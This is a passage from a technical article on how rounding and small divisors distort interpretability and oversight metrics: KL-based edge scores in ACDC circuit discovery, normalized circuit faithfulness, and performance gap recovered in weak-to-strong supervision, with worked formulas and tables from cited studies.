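Such a check can miss errors that both runs share. Changing the batch size would not have exposed most of the noise in Zhu's measurements, because the rounded weights are the same at every batch size. Zhu also estimated a noise floor by shifting each stored activation by up to half a BF16 step and repeating the subtraction. The signal was at least 10 times this floor at every layer tested, but the floor did not include errors in the weights. Recalculating the quantity with both weights and arithmetic in FP32 exposed the noise.

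## Circuit edges scored by KL divergence

In Zhu's study, rounding obscured a small difference between activations. The formula for KL divergence, a standard score for the parts of a circuit, involves a similar cancellation, so a researcher can lose accuracy without writing a subtraction.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that performs a particular task. Researchers search for circuits by treating the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs (the small neural networks between attention steps). An edge links two nodes when one uses the other's output. GPT-2 small, an early language model, has about 32,000 edges.

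### Removing one edge at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates the search. One of the paper's tasks, Greater-than, uses prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model should continue with a number above 17. Each prompt has a corrupted version that does not favor any particular number.

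To test an edge, ACDC runs the model on the original prompt but replaces the signal on that edge with its value from the corrupted prompt. It then compares the probabilities of the next token with those of the full model:

KL = Σᵢ pᵢ (log pᵢ − log qᵢ)

Here p is the full model's distribution and q is the distribution after the change. KL is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. ACDC works backwards from the output and permanently removes an edge if doing so raises the KL by less than a chosen threshold. For Greater-than, it kept 68 edges, all of which researchers had previously found by hand.

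### Why most scores are tiny

Most edges have little to do with any one task, so removing them barely changes the output. KL makes these small effects smaller still. As *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) points out, KL is zero when no edge has been removed and can never be negative, so this point is a minimum and every gradient there is zero. A small change in the logits therefore affects KL only through its square. If removing an edge changes the logit of token i by dᵢ, then

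KL ≈ ½ × the variance of d, with each token weighted by its probability

Halving the change in the logits divides the score by four.

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, measured such scores on indirect object identification (IOI). In this task, a prompt names two people, John and Mary, and breaks off as Mary is giving something to someone, so the model should continue with "John". The median edge score was 8.8 × 10⁻⁷ in GPT-2 small and 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ in the larger GPT-2 medium. By the formula above, these scores correspond to logit changes with standard deviations of about 0.0013 and 0.00024. Adjacent FP32 values near 20 are only 0.0000019 apart, so FP32 logits can still represent changes of this size. The software loses most of the accuracy later, when it converts the logits into a KL value.

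### How the calculation loses a small KL

Yang and colleagues derive the problem for two exponential distributions, which describe waiting times and have one parameter, the rate. If r is the ratio of the two rates, then

KL = r − 1 − log r

Now let r = 1 + x, where x is small. Since log(1 + x) = x − x²/2 + x³/3 − …, the 1 and the x cancel, leaving

KL ≈ x²/2

A computer rounds before this cancellation is complete. It calculates r − log r, which is very close to 1, rounds it, and then subtracts 1. The rounding error is about u, the format's unit roundoff, which is half the spacing just above 1. This is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in FP32 and 5 × 10⁻⁴ in FP16. Dividing the error by the true value gives

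relative error ≈ u / (x²/2) = 2u/x²

In FP32, this exceeds 100% when x is smaller than about 0.00035.

For example, rates of 1 and 1.0001, stored in FP32, have a true KL of 5.0013 × 10⁻⁹. The intermediate result, r − log r, is about 1.000000005. The next FP32 value above 1 is about 1.00000012, so the result rounds to 1. Subtracting 1 then gives exactly 0, so PyTorch returns a KL of zero for two different distributions.

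The KL between two sets of token probabilities has the same weakness. Suppose the full model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and removing an edge changes these to 0.501 and 0.499. The two terms of the KL sum, −0.000999 and 0.001001, add up to 0.000002. An error of only 0.1% in one term would change the total by half. Rounding the log-probabilities can easily matter at this scale. The logarithm of 0.5 is −0.693, and FP32 values near that number are 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. That gap is twice the median edge score in GPT-2 medium.

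### Scores and rankings in FP32

To see how often this affects circuits, Yang and colleagues scored edges with auto-circuit, a library that includes ACDC. They restored each edge after scoring it, so no score depended on earlier removals. As a reference, they calculated the KL divergence in FP64 from the same stored logits. They counted a score as wrong if it was negative or differed from the reference by more than 10%.

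The Docstring task in the table is to complete the documentation of a Python function. The last column shows how many of the 1,000 edges with the highest reference scores were also in the library's top 1,000.

| Task and model | Edges | Format | Wrong scores | Negative scores | Top 1,000 recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 32,477 | FP32 | 19.3% | 1,449 | 100% |
| | | FP16 | 81.4% | 3 | 96.3% |
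| | | BF16 | 2.5% | 3 | 84.9% |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 small | 32,477 | FP32 | 45.8% | 3,271 | 100% |
| | 32,476 | FP16 | 6.8% | 2 | 69.8% |
| IOI, GPT-2 medium | 29,999 | FP32 | 58.8% | 4,401 | 100% |
| | | FP16 | 81.1% | 338 | 37.5% |
| Docstring, 4-layer model | 1,272 | FP32 | 2.4% | 0 | 100% |
| | | FP16 | 54.2% | 10 | 95.9% |

Each row comes from one run on one batch of prompts, and the GPT-2 medium edges are a 13% sample. The Docstring model has only 1,272 edges, so its top 1,000 includes most of them and is weak evidence about the ranking.

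In FP32, the library's scores were wrong for 19%, 46% and 59% of edges in the three GPT-2 settings, but the top 1,000 edges were the same as in the reference in all three. The errors affected only small scores. For IOI on GPT-2 small, no score above 10⁻⁶ was wrong, but 9% of those between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ were, as were 73% of those between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ and at least 97% of those below 10⁻⁸. GPT-2 medium had more wrong scores because its scores were smaller, but one pair of models is not enough evidence that this is true of larger models in general.

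How much FP32 errors change a circuit depends on the threshold. At 10⁻⁶, they put 84 edges on the wrong side of the threshold for IOI on GPT-2 small, 25 for Greater-than and 23 for GPT-2 medium. At 10⁻⁴, they misplaced none. FP32 errors are therefore unlikely to change which edges look most important, but they can invalidate a claim about weak edges, such as how many have any effect.

A circuit may work the same way even when its list of edges changes. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC repeatedly on the same copying task in five Pythia models and got different sets of edges that performed the same computation.

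### Scores and rankings in 16-bit formats

Rankings were less reliable in 16-bit formats. On GPT-2 medium in FP16, the library recovered 38% of the top 1,000 edges, and 9,829 of the 29,999 edges fell on the wrong side of a 10⁻⁴ threshold. On GPT-2 small, the library gave wrong scores to 341 of the 739 edges in the published IOI circuit.

The share of wrong scores is a poor guide to how much the ranking changes. For IOI on GPT-2 small, the library recovered 96% of the top 1,000 edges in FP16, where 81% of scores were wrong, but only 85% in BF16, where 2.5% were wrong. An error below 10% does not count as wrong, but it can reorder edges with close scores. BF16 also keeps so few digits that close scores often become equal. Even when Yang and colleagues calculated the KL accurately and then rounded it to BF16, they recovered only 98% of the top 1,000.

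BF16 is coarser than FP16 but produced fewer wrong scores, probably because of rounding noise in the model itself. Replacing the signal on one edge changes the numbers that later layers process and how those numbers round, so the logits shift slightly even if the edge is irrelevant. KL depends on the square of these shifts, so they always raise the score and do not average out over more prompts. For IOI on GPT-2 small, the median score was 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ in FP16, about 240 times the FP32 value.

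BF16 rounding errors are about eight times as large as those in FP16, which should make this noise about 64 times as large when measured by KL. The error in the KL calculation itself grows only about eightfold, so BF16 scores are larger relative to that error, even though they contain more noise.

A same-model comparison supports this explanation. Yang and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the same text in one pass and then one token at a time. The true KL between the two runs was 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ in FP16 and 1.1 × 10⁻³ in BF16, about 61 times as large. PyTorch's usual KL function, kl_div, misstated the FP16 value by 684% but the BF16 value by only 19%.

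Calculating the KL accurately cannot remove this noise from the logits. When Yang and colleagues compared the FP16 reference scores with those from FP32, the rank correlation was 0.63 on each of the two GPT-2 small tasks and 0.39 on GPT-2 medium. It was 0.999 on the Docstring model, whose edges had much larger effects. A researcher who wants the FP32 ranking on GPT-2 therefore has to run the model in FP32.

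The researchers also ran ACDC normally, removing edges as it went, for IOI on GPT-2 small. More accurate KL calculations did not bring the 16-bit circuits measurably closer to the FP32 circuit, with at most 3.3% more edges in agreement. Each decision affects all later ones, so even two accurate KL methods produced circuits that differed considerably. Noise in the model's BF16 outputs made ACDC keep over 99.9% of edges at thresholds up to 10⁻⁴, whichever KL method it used.

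### Errors in the function and in its inputs

Yang and colleagues distinguish two sources of error in a KL value. Operator error arises inside the KL function and can be removed by using a better function. In the exponential example, the inputs were exact but the calculation returned zero. Input error is already present in the rounded probabilities or log-probabilities that the function receives, so a better function can't remove it.

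PyTorch's documentation gives two formulas for kl_div. If the target t is a probability and x is the other distribution's log-probability, each term is t(log t − x). If t is also a log-probability, each term is eᵗ(t − x). The second formula, which auto-circuit uses, has very little operator error in the forward calculation. Most of the errors in the edge scores therefore probably came from rounding the log-probabilities beforehand, although Yang and colleagues did not measure rounding and operator error separately for edges.

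They did so for compressed copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using probability targets in FP16. For one 8-bit copy, the standard function understated the average KL from the original model by 19.0%. A repaired version gave the best possible FP16 result for its inputs on every token, but it overstated the average by 16.5% and was still off by at least 1% on 98.8% of tokens. For copies compressed to 3 or 4 bits, the true KL was between 0.1 and 1, and every method that returned a finite value was accurate to within about 0.1%.

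A user reported the same problem in the PyTorch forum thread *KL divergence negative with AMP*. The correct KL was about 4.1 × 10⁻⁶, and neither of PyTorch's two KL functions returned it when the inputs were already in FP16.

### Why clamping hides the error

PyTorch users have reported negative KL values since 2019, and a common reply is to clamp them to zero. In the forum thread *Torch.nn.functional.kl_div doesn't work as expected*, the reply attributes the negative value to round-off error and suggests clamping if the result must be non-negative.

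Clamping hides the error in negative scores without recovering the correct values, and it leaves every wrong positive score unchanged. In the three GPT-2 settings in FP32, only about a quarter of the wrong scores were negative. For IOI on GPT-2 small in FP16, clamping would have changed only the 3 negative scores among roughly 26,400 wrong ones.

Clamping each KL value before averaging also biases the average upward, because it raises the negative values but does not lower the positive ones that are too high. Clamping does not affect a simple threshold test, since zero and negative scores are both below the threshold.

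### Calculating KL from the logits

Using a more precise format for the last step cannot correct input error, just as converting tied BF16 logits to FP32 cannot separate them. It may not fully correct operator error either. Two FP32 rates near 1 can differ by as little as x = 2⁻²⁴. FP64 has a unit roundoff of 2⁻⁵³, so the exponential formula can still have a relative error of

2 × 2⁻⁵³ / (2⁻²⁴)² = 2⁻⁴, or about 6%

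Yang and colleagues tested the formulas for 18 families of distributions in 23 configurations. In 22 of these configurations, evaluating the formulas in FP64 still left 7% to 51% of the results for FP32 inputs significantly wrong. These rates do not measure how often errors occur in practice, because the researchers deliberately included many KL values as small as 10⁻¹⁵.

Their repair for language models starts from the logits and rearranges the formula so that nothing large has to cancel. Let wᵢ = log(pᵢ/qᵢ). The software can find wᵢ by subtracting the two logits for token i and then subtracting a constant that is the same for every token. This avoids rounding the probabilities first. Then

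KL = Σᵢ qᵢ (wᵢ e^wᵢ − e^wᵢ + 1)

This matches the usual formula because the added terms, qᵢ − qᵢe^wᵢ, equal qᵢ − pᵢ and sum to zero. Each bracket is now zero or positive, and close to wᵢ²/2 when wᵢ is small. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.501 and 0.499, the terms become 0.000000999 and 0.000001001. Both are positive, so a small relative error in either causes only a small relative error in the total. The bracket still involves cancellation when wᵢ is close to zero, so the software evaluates it there with a series that begins wᵢ²/2.

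With this method, none of the edge scores were wrong in FP32, and at most 0.02% were wrong in FP16. It recovered all of the top 1,000 edges in FP32 and at least 99.9% of them in FP16. Close agreement is expected because the method and the reference both use FP64 and start from the same logits.

The new formula may be unnecessary for scoring edges if the software converts the logits to FP64 before computing probabilities. When Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was compared with itself, PyTorch's ordinary functions in FP64 agreed with the reference to within one part in a million, even for KL values below 10⁻¹⁰. On an A100 GPU, the FP64 calculation took 1.2 to 4.9 times as long as the standard calculation, while the new formula took 3 to 22 times as long.

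The formula matters more in training, where a model may start out identical to its target. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) shows that standard code can produce a nonzero gradient even when a student model's logits equal its teacher's, and offers a closely related repair. Yang and colleagues trained exact copies of a small teacher network with KL as the only loss, so the copies should not have changed. With standard code, the copies drifted, and in the worst setting a copy's top choice differed from the teacher's on 97% of inputs. Repairing kl_div alone made no difference, because the false gradient came from the step that turns logits into log-probabilities. With the calculation from logits, no weight changed in any run.

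### Infinite and zero values from underflow

In exact arithmetic, softmax gives every token a probability above zero. On a computer, a probability too small for its number format becomes zero, which is called underflow. In FP32, this happens when a token's logit is more than about 104 below the highest one. In FP16, it happens at a much smaller gap because the smallest positive number is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. In the Qwen model, which has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, about 38% of the FP16 probabilities became zero.

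If q underflows to zero for a token that p gives a positive probability, log q becomes negative infinity and the KL becomes infinite. PyTorch's KL function for categorical distributions returned infinity for 98.0% and 97.1% of tokens in the two 8-bit copies of the Qwen model, although the true average KLs were below 0.002. Calculating log-probabilities directly from the logits avoids this problem because the logarithm of a tiny probability is a finite negative number.

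Underflow can also make a real difference look like zero. By default, kl_div uses the "mean" setting, which divides the total by the vocabulary size as well as the number of positions in the text. PyTorch warns that this does not return the true KL. For the 8-bit copy with a true average of 4.5 × 10⁻⁴, dividing by the vocabulary size of 151,936 gives 3 × 10⁻⁹, which FP16 rounds to zero. The function returned zero for both 8-bit copies. The "batchmean" setting, which divides only by the number of positions, gave nonzero averages in FP16.

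In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) got infinite KL values when searching for circuits in Pythia-160M. They found that softmax probabilities underflowed in both FP32 and FP64, so they reported differences in logits or probabilities instead. Their experiments with KL did not lead to qualitatively different conclusions.

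## Circuit faithfulness divided by a small model effect

After a search such as ACDC finds a circuit, researchers check how much of the model's behavior the circuit reproduces. They usually measure this with normalized faithfulness, a ratio-normalized score that divides by the full model's effect. When that effect is small on a prompt, the score can be far from its ideal value of 1 even if the circuit's output is close to the model's.

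### How the score works

The measurement requires a pair of prompts. In the subject-verb agreement task used by Wu and colleagues, the clean prompt "The book on the table" takes a singular verb, and the corrupted prompt "The books on the table" takes a plural one. The output M is the total probability of singular verbs minus that of plural verbs.

To run the circuit alone, researchers give the model the clean prompt but hold every edge outside the circuit at its value from the corrupted prompt. Then

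faithfulness = (circuit's M on clean − M on corrupted) / (full model's M on clean − M on corrupted)

The circuit and the full model give the same output on the corrupted prompt, because every edge then has its corrupted value. Suppose M is −0.5 for both on that prompt, and on the clean prompt it is 0.3 for the full model and 0.1 for the circuit. The model's effect is 0.8 and the circuit's is 0.6, so the faithfulness is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

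Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, scale the effect of single components in the same way and note that the result typically lies between 0 and 1. The formula does not guarantee this. A circuit's score exceeds 1 if the circuit leaves out parts of the model that work against the correct answer, such as the attention heads in GPT-2 small that lower the model's score for the correct name in the IOI task.

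The score is negative if the circuit and the full model move the output in opposite directions. The divisor is negative when the full model does better on the corrupted prompt than on the clean one. A circuit that also does better on the corrupted prompt then gets a positive score.

### Scores of 20 and 80 on a single sentence

Wu and colleagues report unfaithfulness, |1 − faithfulness|, so the best value is 0. They built a separate circuit of about 826 edges in GPT-2 small for each sentence of the form "The [plural noun] from the [plural noun]". Most had low unfaithfulness, but one had a value near 20. For that sentence, unfaithfulness was 0.267 with 31 edges and rose to about 80 as the circuit grew.

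It is odd for a score to get worse as the circuit approaches the full model. The researchers attribute this to small circuits matching the model on one prompt by coincidence. Adding edges to such a circuit may bring it closer to the model on most inputs but move it further away on that prompt. To reduce this noise, they gave each circuit size the worst score found at that size or any larger one.

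They then compared these scores with the size of the model's effect and found that sentences with small effects tended to have high unfaithfulness. When they measured the gap between the circuit's output and the model's without dividing it by the model's effect, the correlation reversed, and sentences with larger effects tended to have larger gaps. The extreme scores therefore did not come from circuits whose outputs were very far from the model's.

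The definition of M leads to the same conclusion. M always lies between −1 and 1, so its values for the circuit and the model can differ by at most 2. An unfaithfulness of 80 means that this difference was 80 times the model's effect, so the effect was at most 2/80, or 0.025. Switching the noun from singular to plural barely changed the model's preference, so there was almost no effect for the circuit to reproduce.

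The negative correlation alone would be weak evidence, because dividing by a quantity tends to create a negative correlation with it. Even if the gaps were unrelated to the effects, the sentences with the smallest effects would tend to score worst. The positive correlation between the undivided gap and the effect is more informative. Together, the two correlations suggest that the gap grows with the effect, but less than proportionally.

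The pattern generally held for three tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. Many of the correlations were not statistically significant, particularly where the circuits matched the model well on every example. For Greater-than, the undivided gap first rose with the effect and then fell, so Wu and colleagues left out examples in the top 30% of each template's range of effects. That weakens the evidence from this task, although it still shows that weak effects do not produce large gaps.

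The undivided gap can reveal a real failure. In another experiment, the researchers applied the circuit they had found for one sentence to a second sentence with a different structure. The full model favored the correct verb form by 0.12 and the second sentence's own circuit favored it by 0.07, but the first sentence's circuit favored the wrong form by 0.22.

### Why circuits miss more of a weak effect

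Dividing by the model effect explains why the same gap gives a worse score when the effect is small, but not why the gap shrinks more slowly than the effect. Wu and colleagues attribute the slower shrinking to "selective contribution scaling."

The search method scores each edge by its contribution to the model's effect. For any set of edges that carries the whole signal from input to output, the scores add up to the full effect. The top-ranked edges contribute much more in sentences with strong effects than in sentences with weak effects, while the many low-ranked edges contribute about the same in both. The low-ranked edges therefore supply a larger share of a weak effect, so a circuit with a fixed number of top-ranked edges leaves out a larger share of it.

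The invented example below reproduces both correlations. The circuit contains only the top edges, and the contributions simply add.

| Sentence | Top edges | Other edges | Model's effect | Faithfulness | Undivided gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong effect | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| Weak effect | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The researchers measured each step of this explanation. Weaker effects correlated with contributions spread further down the ranking, a wider spread with a smaller share inside the circuit, and a smaller share with higher unfaithfulness. These correlations support the explanation but don't prove that each step causes the next.

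An unfaithfulness above 1, such as 20, requires contributions that oppose each other. If all contributions were positive, the highest unfaithfulness would be 1, for a circuit that captured nothing and so had a faithfulness of 0. For example, if the edges in the circuit add 0.21 and the omitted edges subtract 0.20, the model's effect is 0.01, the faithfulness is 21 and the unfaithfulness is 20. So even in exact arithmetic, an effect can be small because two larger influences nearly cancel.

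Wu and colleagues call the variation between examples largely benign. That is reasonable for the most extreme scores, which reflect the divisor more than the circuit. But a circuit that captures half of a weak effect is less complete for that sentence than one that captures 89% of a strong effect, whatever formula is used.

### A score limited to between 0 and 1

Weak effects are harder to avoid when the prompts are real questions instead of sentences built from a template. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) looked for the circuit behind a model's answer to a single question. It tested Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on questions from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. The corrupted version of each prompt kept the answer options but replaced the question with "Which is the most possible answer?"

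The table shows three marketing questions. Here M is the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones. The last column gives normalized deviation faithfulness (NDF), the alternative that Wu and Barez propose.

| Question | Model, original | Model, corrupted | Circuit, original | Faithfulness | NDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0 |
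| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0 |

For the first question, the model's effect is −0.04 − (−0.16) = 0.12 and the circuit's is 0.10 − (−0.16) = 0.26. Dividing the circuit's effect by the model's gives 2.17, and the published 2.15 presumably comes from unrounded values. Because the three inputs are rounded to two decimals, the ratio could be anywhere from 2.0 to about 2.4.

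The circuit is a poor account of what the model does, because it favors the correct answer while the model slightly favors the wrong ones. Yet its score is above 2, which seems to mean that it recovers more than twice the model's performance. On the second question, the model did better without seeing the question, which makes the divisor −0.22. The circuit did even worse than the model, so its score is positive.

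NDF measures how far the ordinary score is from 1, in either direction, and limits that distance to 1:

NDF = 1 − min(|1 − faithfulness|, 1)

For the first question, the distance is 1.15, which the formula limits to 1, so the NDF is 0. For the second, the distance is 0.32, so the NDF is 0.68. NDF equals the ordinary score when that score is between 0 and 1, falls as the score rises from 1 to 2, and is 0 when the score is below 0 or above 2.

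This makes averages much more stable. On 152 astronomy questions, the average ordinary score still fluctuated widely as the circuits grew. With NDF, one question can change the average by at most 1/152, or about 0.007.

However, NDF still divides by the model's effect. Suppose a circuit's output differs from the model's by 0.05. Its NDF is 0.90 if the model's effect is 0.5, 0.17 if the effect is 0.06, and 0 if it is 0.04. A circuit with no effect and a circuit whose error is 80 times the model's effect both get an NDF of 0. The formula also ignores the direction of an error, so noise biases a perfect circuit's score downward.

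Wu and Barez tested whether NDF identifies useful circuits. From 986 prompts on gender bias, they selected 50 for which GPT-2 small gave the stereotypical gender a probability more than 0.5 higher than the other gender. They found ten circuits for each prompt, using the prompt and nine paraphrases, and kept the 32 prompts whose best circuit had an NDF above 0.8. They then used sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into interpretable features, to find the gender-related features in the best and worst circuits and switch them off.

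Switching off the features from the best circuits reduced the bias by 0.81 logits on average, compared with 0.23 for the worst. The best circuits contained more of these features, but that does not fully explain the difference, because the reduction per feature was also larger (0.073 against 0.014).

This is good evidence that a high NDF is meaningful, but it does not show that NDF is better than ordinary faithfulness, since the two agree between 0 and 1. The test also provides little evidence about small divisors, because the researchers chose prompts with a strong bias.

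The way they chose circuits could also have raised the scores. For MMLU, they took the best of ten circuits for each question and report an average NDF of about 0.6 for circuits with 1.3% of the model's edges. Picking the highest of several noisy scores favors circuits whose errors happen to raise their scores. But on the astronomy questions, the best of ten random circuits of that size scored only about 0.2, so this selection is unlikely to explain most of the result.

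### Averaging ratios or dividing averages

A study usually reports one score for a whole set of prompts, which it can calculate in two ways:

mean of ratios = average of (circuit's effect / model's effect)

ratio of means = (average circuit's effect) / (average model's effect)

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed that the choice matters for the best-known circuit, the one for IOI in GPT-2 small. Its discoverers used the ratio of means and reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. The mean of ratios gave a substantially higher figure. Some individual prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. (This version of the score uses a baseline of zero, dividing the circuit's logit difference by the model's without subtracting the result for a corrupted prompt.)

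Two invented prompts are enough to show the difference.

| Prompt | Circuit's effect | Model's effect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5.00 |
| Average | 1.75 | 2.05 | 2.88 |

The mean of ratios is 2.88, which suggests that the circuit greatly exaggerates the model's behavior. The ratio of means is 1.75/2.05, or 0.85, which suggests that the circuit recovers most of that behavior. The ratio of means weights each prompt's ratio by the prompt's share of the model's total effect, which is 98% for prompt 1 and only 2% for prompt 2.

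Researchers use both versions. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) divides one average by another. *The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of how models check arithmetic, averages the ratios from individual prompts and uses the result to decide when a circuit is complete. The search starts with 100 edges, adds 20 at a time and stops when faithfulness is between 99% and 101%. In a set of 1,000 prompts, one prompt with an unfaithfulness of 20 (2,000%) would shift the average by 2 percentage points, enough to put an otherwise perfect circuit outside that range.

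Wu and colleagues prefer the ratio of means for two reasons. Most search methods choose edges by their average score over all prompts, so the circuit is meant to explain the total effect. The ratio of means also gives little weight to prompts with weak effects, where a poor score may not mean the circuit has a serious fault.

In a ratio of means, errors on different prompts can cancel. If the model's effect is 4 on each of two prompts and the circuit's is 0 on one and 8 on the other, the ratio is 1, a perfect score, although the circuit is wrong on both. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit matched the model on average but not on many single prompts, and they advise researchers to examine the worst cases too. The divisor can also be small if the model's positive and negative effects nearly cancel.

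A researcher can report the ratio of means with a confidence interval, alongside the undivided gaps for individual prompts. The ratio describes the overall effect, and the gaps show errors that cancel in the average, without a small divisor inflating them.

### Adding rounding error to a small divisor

All the examples so far would cause trouble even in exact arithmetic. In low precision, a small divisor is also subject to cancellation error. The following illustration uses invented logits and a baseline of zero.

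Suppose the full model gives the correct answer a logit of 20.30 and the wrong answer 20.20, a difference of 0.10. The circuit gives them 20.30 and 20.15, a difference of 0.15, so its exact faithfulness is 0.15/0.10 = 1.5. In BF16, the model's logits both round to 20.25, so their difference, the divisor, becomes zero. The circuit's logits round to 20.25 and 20.125, a difference of 0.125, so the computed faithfulness is infinite. Adding a tiny constant to the divisor, a common safeguard against division by zero, would make the score enormous instead of infinite.

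The result depends on where the logits fall between BF16 values. If both of the model's logits were 0.02 higher, they would round to 20.375 and 20.25, and the faithfulness would be 0.125/0.125, or 1. BF16 values near 20 are 0.125 apart, so a true difference of 0.10 can only become 0 or 0.125, and one of 0.15 can only become 0.125 or 0.25. The next table gives the chance of each outcome if the logits are equally likely to fall anywhere between BF16 values and the positions of the circuit's and the model's logits are independent.

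| Circuit's difference | Model's difference | Chance | Faithfulness | NDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (exact) | 0.10 (exact) | | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.125 | 0.125 | 64% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| 0.125 or 0.25 | 0 | 20% | Infinite | 0 |

The correct value of 1.5 never appears. NDF removes the infinity, but it scores a circuit as either perfect or a complete failure when the correct score is 0.5.

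Over many prompts like this one, the mean of ratios is infinite, and leaving out the infinite cases gives 1.2. The ratio of means gives the correct 1.5, because unbiased rounding errors cancel and the rounded differences still average 0.15 for the circuit and 0.10 for the model.

The illustration leaves out errors from earlier layers, which could even reverse the sign of this divisor.

No published study appears to have measured how rounding and a small divisor together affect a faithfulness score. Rounding probably contributed little to the extreme values that Wu and colleagues found, since they mention only FP32 and FP64 when describing their numerical problems with KL divergence.

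In *PAHQ*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran ACDC on the IOI task after reducing GPT-2's weights and activations from 32 to 8 bits. The search became much worse at identifying the edges of the known circuit. They attribute this to small differences rounding to zero or disappearing when the model adds them to larger numbers. They therefore keep the attention head under test in FP32 and use lower precision elsewhere. They tested which edges the search finds, at a much lower precision than BF16, and did not examine the divisor of a faithfulness score.

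*Finite Interaction Lens* (Fujisawa, 2026) measures a small difference without dividing it. The difference shows how two changes to the internal representation of an image interact in Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, a model that processes images and text. Like Zhu's measure for merged models, the calculation adds and subtracts four outputs, so rounding can hide the result. Yet using ordinary BF16 multiplication in part of one layer led to the same choices as FP32 in both tasks that required selecting a candidate. An inaccurate difference can therefore be good enough for choosing between options, but a ratio also needs an accurate divisor.

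A researcher could measure the combined error with existing methods. They could run the same circuit on the same prompts in BF16 and FP32, then compare each effect, the circuit's and the model's, across the two formats before dividing the circuit's effect by the model's.

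## Performance gap recovered: dividing by the gap between two models

Weak-to-strong supervision means training a capable model on labels from a less capable one. Safety researchers expect that people will eventually have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, and they study this problem by using the weak model in place of the human supervisor. The usual score, performance gap recovered (PGR), has the same form as circuit faithfulness. Its divisor is the difference in performance between two trained models, so it includes errors from training and testing both models.

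### Training a strong model on weak labels

Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the method and the score. They used models from the GPT-4 family on language benchmarks, chess puzzles and ChatGPT preference data. An experiment of this kind needs three models. A small model learns the task from correct labels, and its score is the floor. It then labels new examples, with some mistakes, and a large model called the student learns from those labels. A second copy of the large model learns from correct labels, and its score is the ceiling. Then

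PGR = (student − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor is 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.5. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have if trained on correct labels.

The score falls outside this range when a student does worse than its teacher or beats the ceiling, which is only another trained model. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), a study of models that predict human preferences, students trained with the best method scored 0.11 points above the ceiling on average when the test data came from the same source as the training data.

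*Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains how a student can outperform its teacher. Suppose the teacher recognizes a car's brand from its overall design and the student recognizes it from the logo. The teacher's mistakes depend on design details that have little to do with the logo, so in the student's training they act like random label errors and mostly average out over many examples. Where both models rely on the same features, the student copies the mistakes.

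The theory assumes that both models are capable of the task and that most of their error comes from noise in the teacher's training labels. Let the teacher use d_w independent features and the student d_s, with an overlap of d_o. If the teacher learns from n noisy labels and the student from N of the teacher's labels, their errors are proportional to

teacher: d_w / n

student: d_o / n + (d_s / N) × (d_w − d_o) / n

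For example, with d_w = 100, d_s = 50, d_o = 20, n = 1,000 and N = 5,000, the teacher's error is 0.1 and the student's is about 0.021. By the first formula, a teacher with more labels has a lower error. This raises the floor and narrows the gap unless the ceiling rises as much.

### When the floor and ceiling nearly meet

The research group EleutherAI trained Llama 3 8B on labels from Qwen1.5-0.5B for 25 language datasets and measured performance by AUROC. On four datasets, the floor, student and ceiling models all scored above 0.999, so the gap that PGR divides by was less than 0.001. If the floor were 0.9992 and the ceiling 0.9994, a student at 0.9993 would have a PGR of 0.5, and one at 0.9995 would have a PGR of 1.5. EleutherAI left these four datasets out of its other results, which is reasonable because there was almost no gap to recover. PGR was positive on the remaining 21.

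EleutherAI also tried replacing the student with probes on the strong model's activations. Some probes had such low PGRs that a graph of the results cuts them off. A very low PGR can come from a poor probe or a narrow gap, and readers cannot tell which from the ratio alone. Another of EleutherAI's graphs avoids this ambiguity by showing the probe's AUROC minus the weak labels' AUROC.

The size of the gap also depends on how researchers train the ceiling. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, even the best method left students tested on data from a new source 5.45 points below a model trained on correct labels from that source. The study splits this shortfall into the loss from moving to a new source with correct labels and the further loss from using weak labels. Suppose the floor is 60%, the student scores 68%, and the ceiling is 70% when trained on the original source but 75% when trained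 on the new one. The student's PGR is then 0.80 with the first ceiling and 0.53 with the second.

### The standard error of the ratio

Let S, W and C be the measured scores of the student, the weak floor and the strong ceiling. The gap is D = C − W, and R is the PGR. Small errors in the three scores, written δS, δW and δC, change R by approximately

δR ≈ [δS − R × δC − (1 − R) × δW] / D

If the errors are independent and each has standard error s, their variances add:

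standard error of R ≈ (s / D) × √(1 + R² + (1 − R)²)

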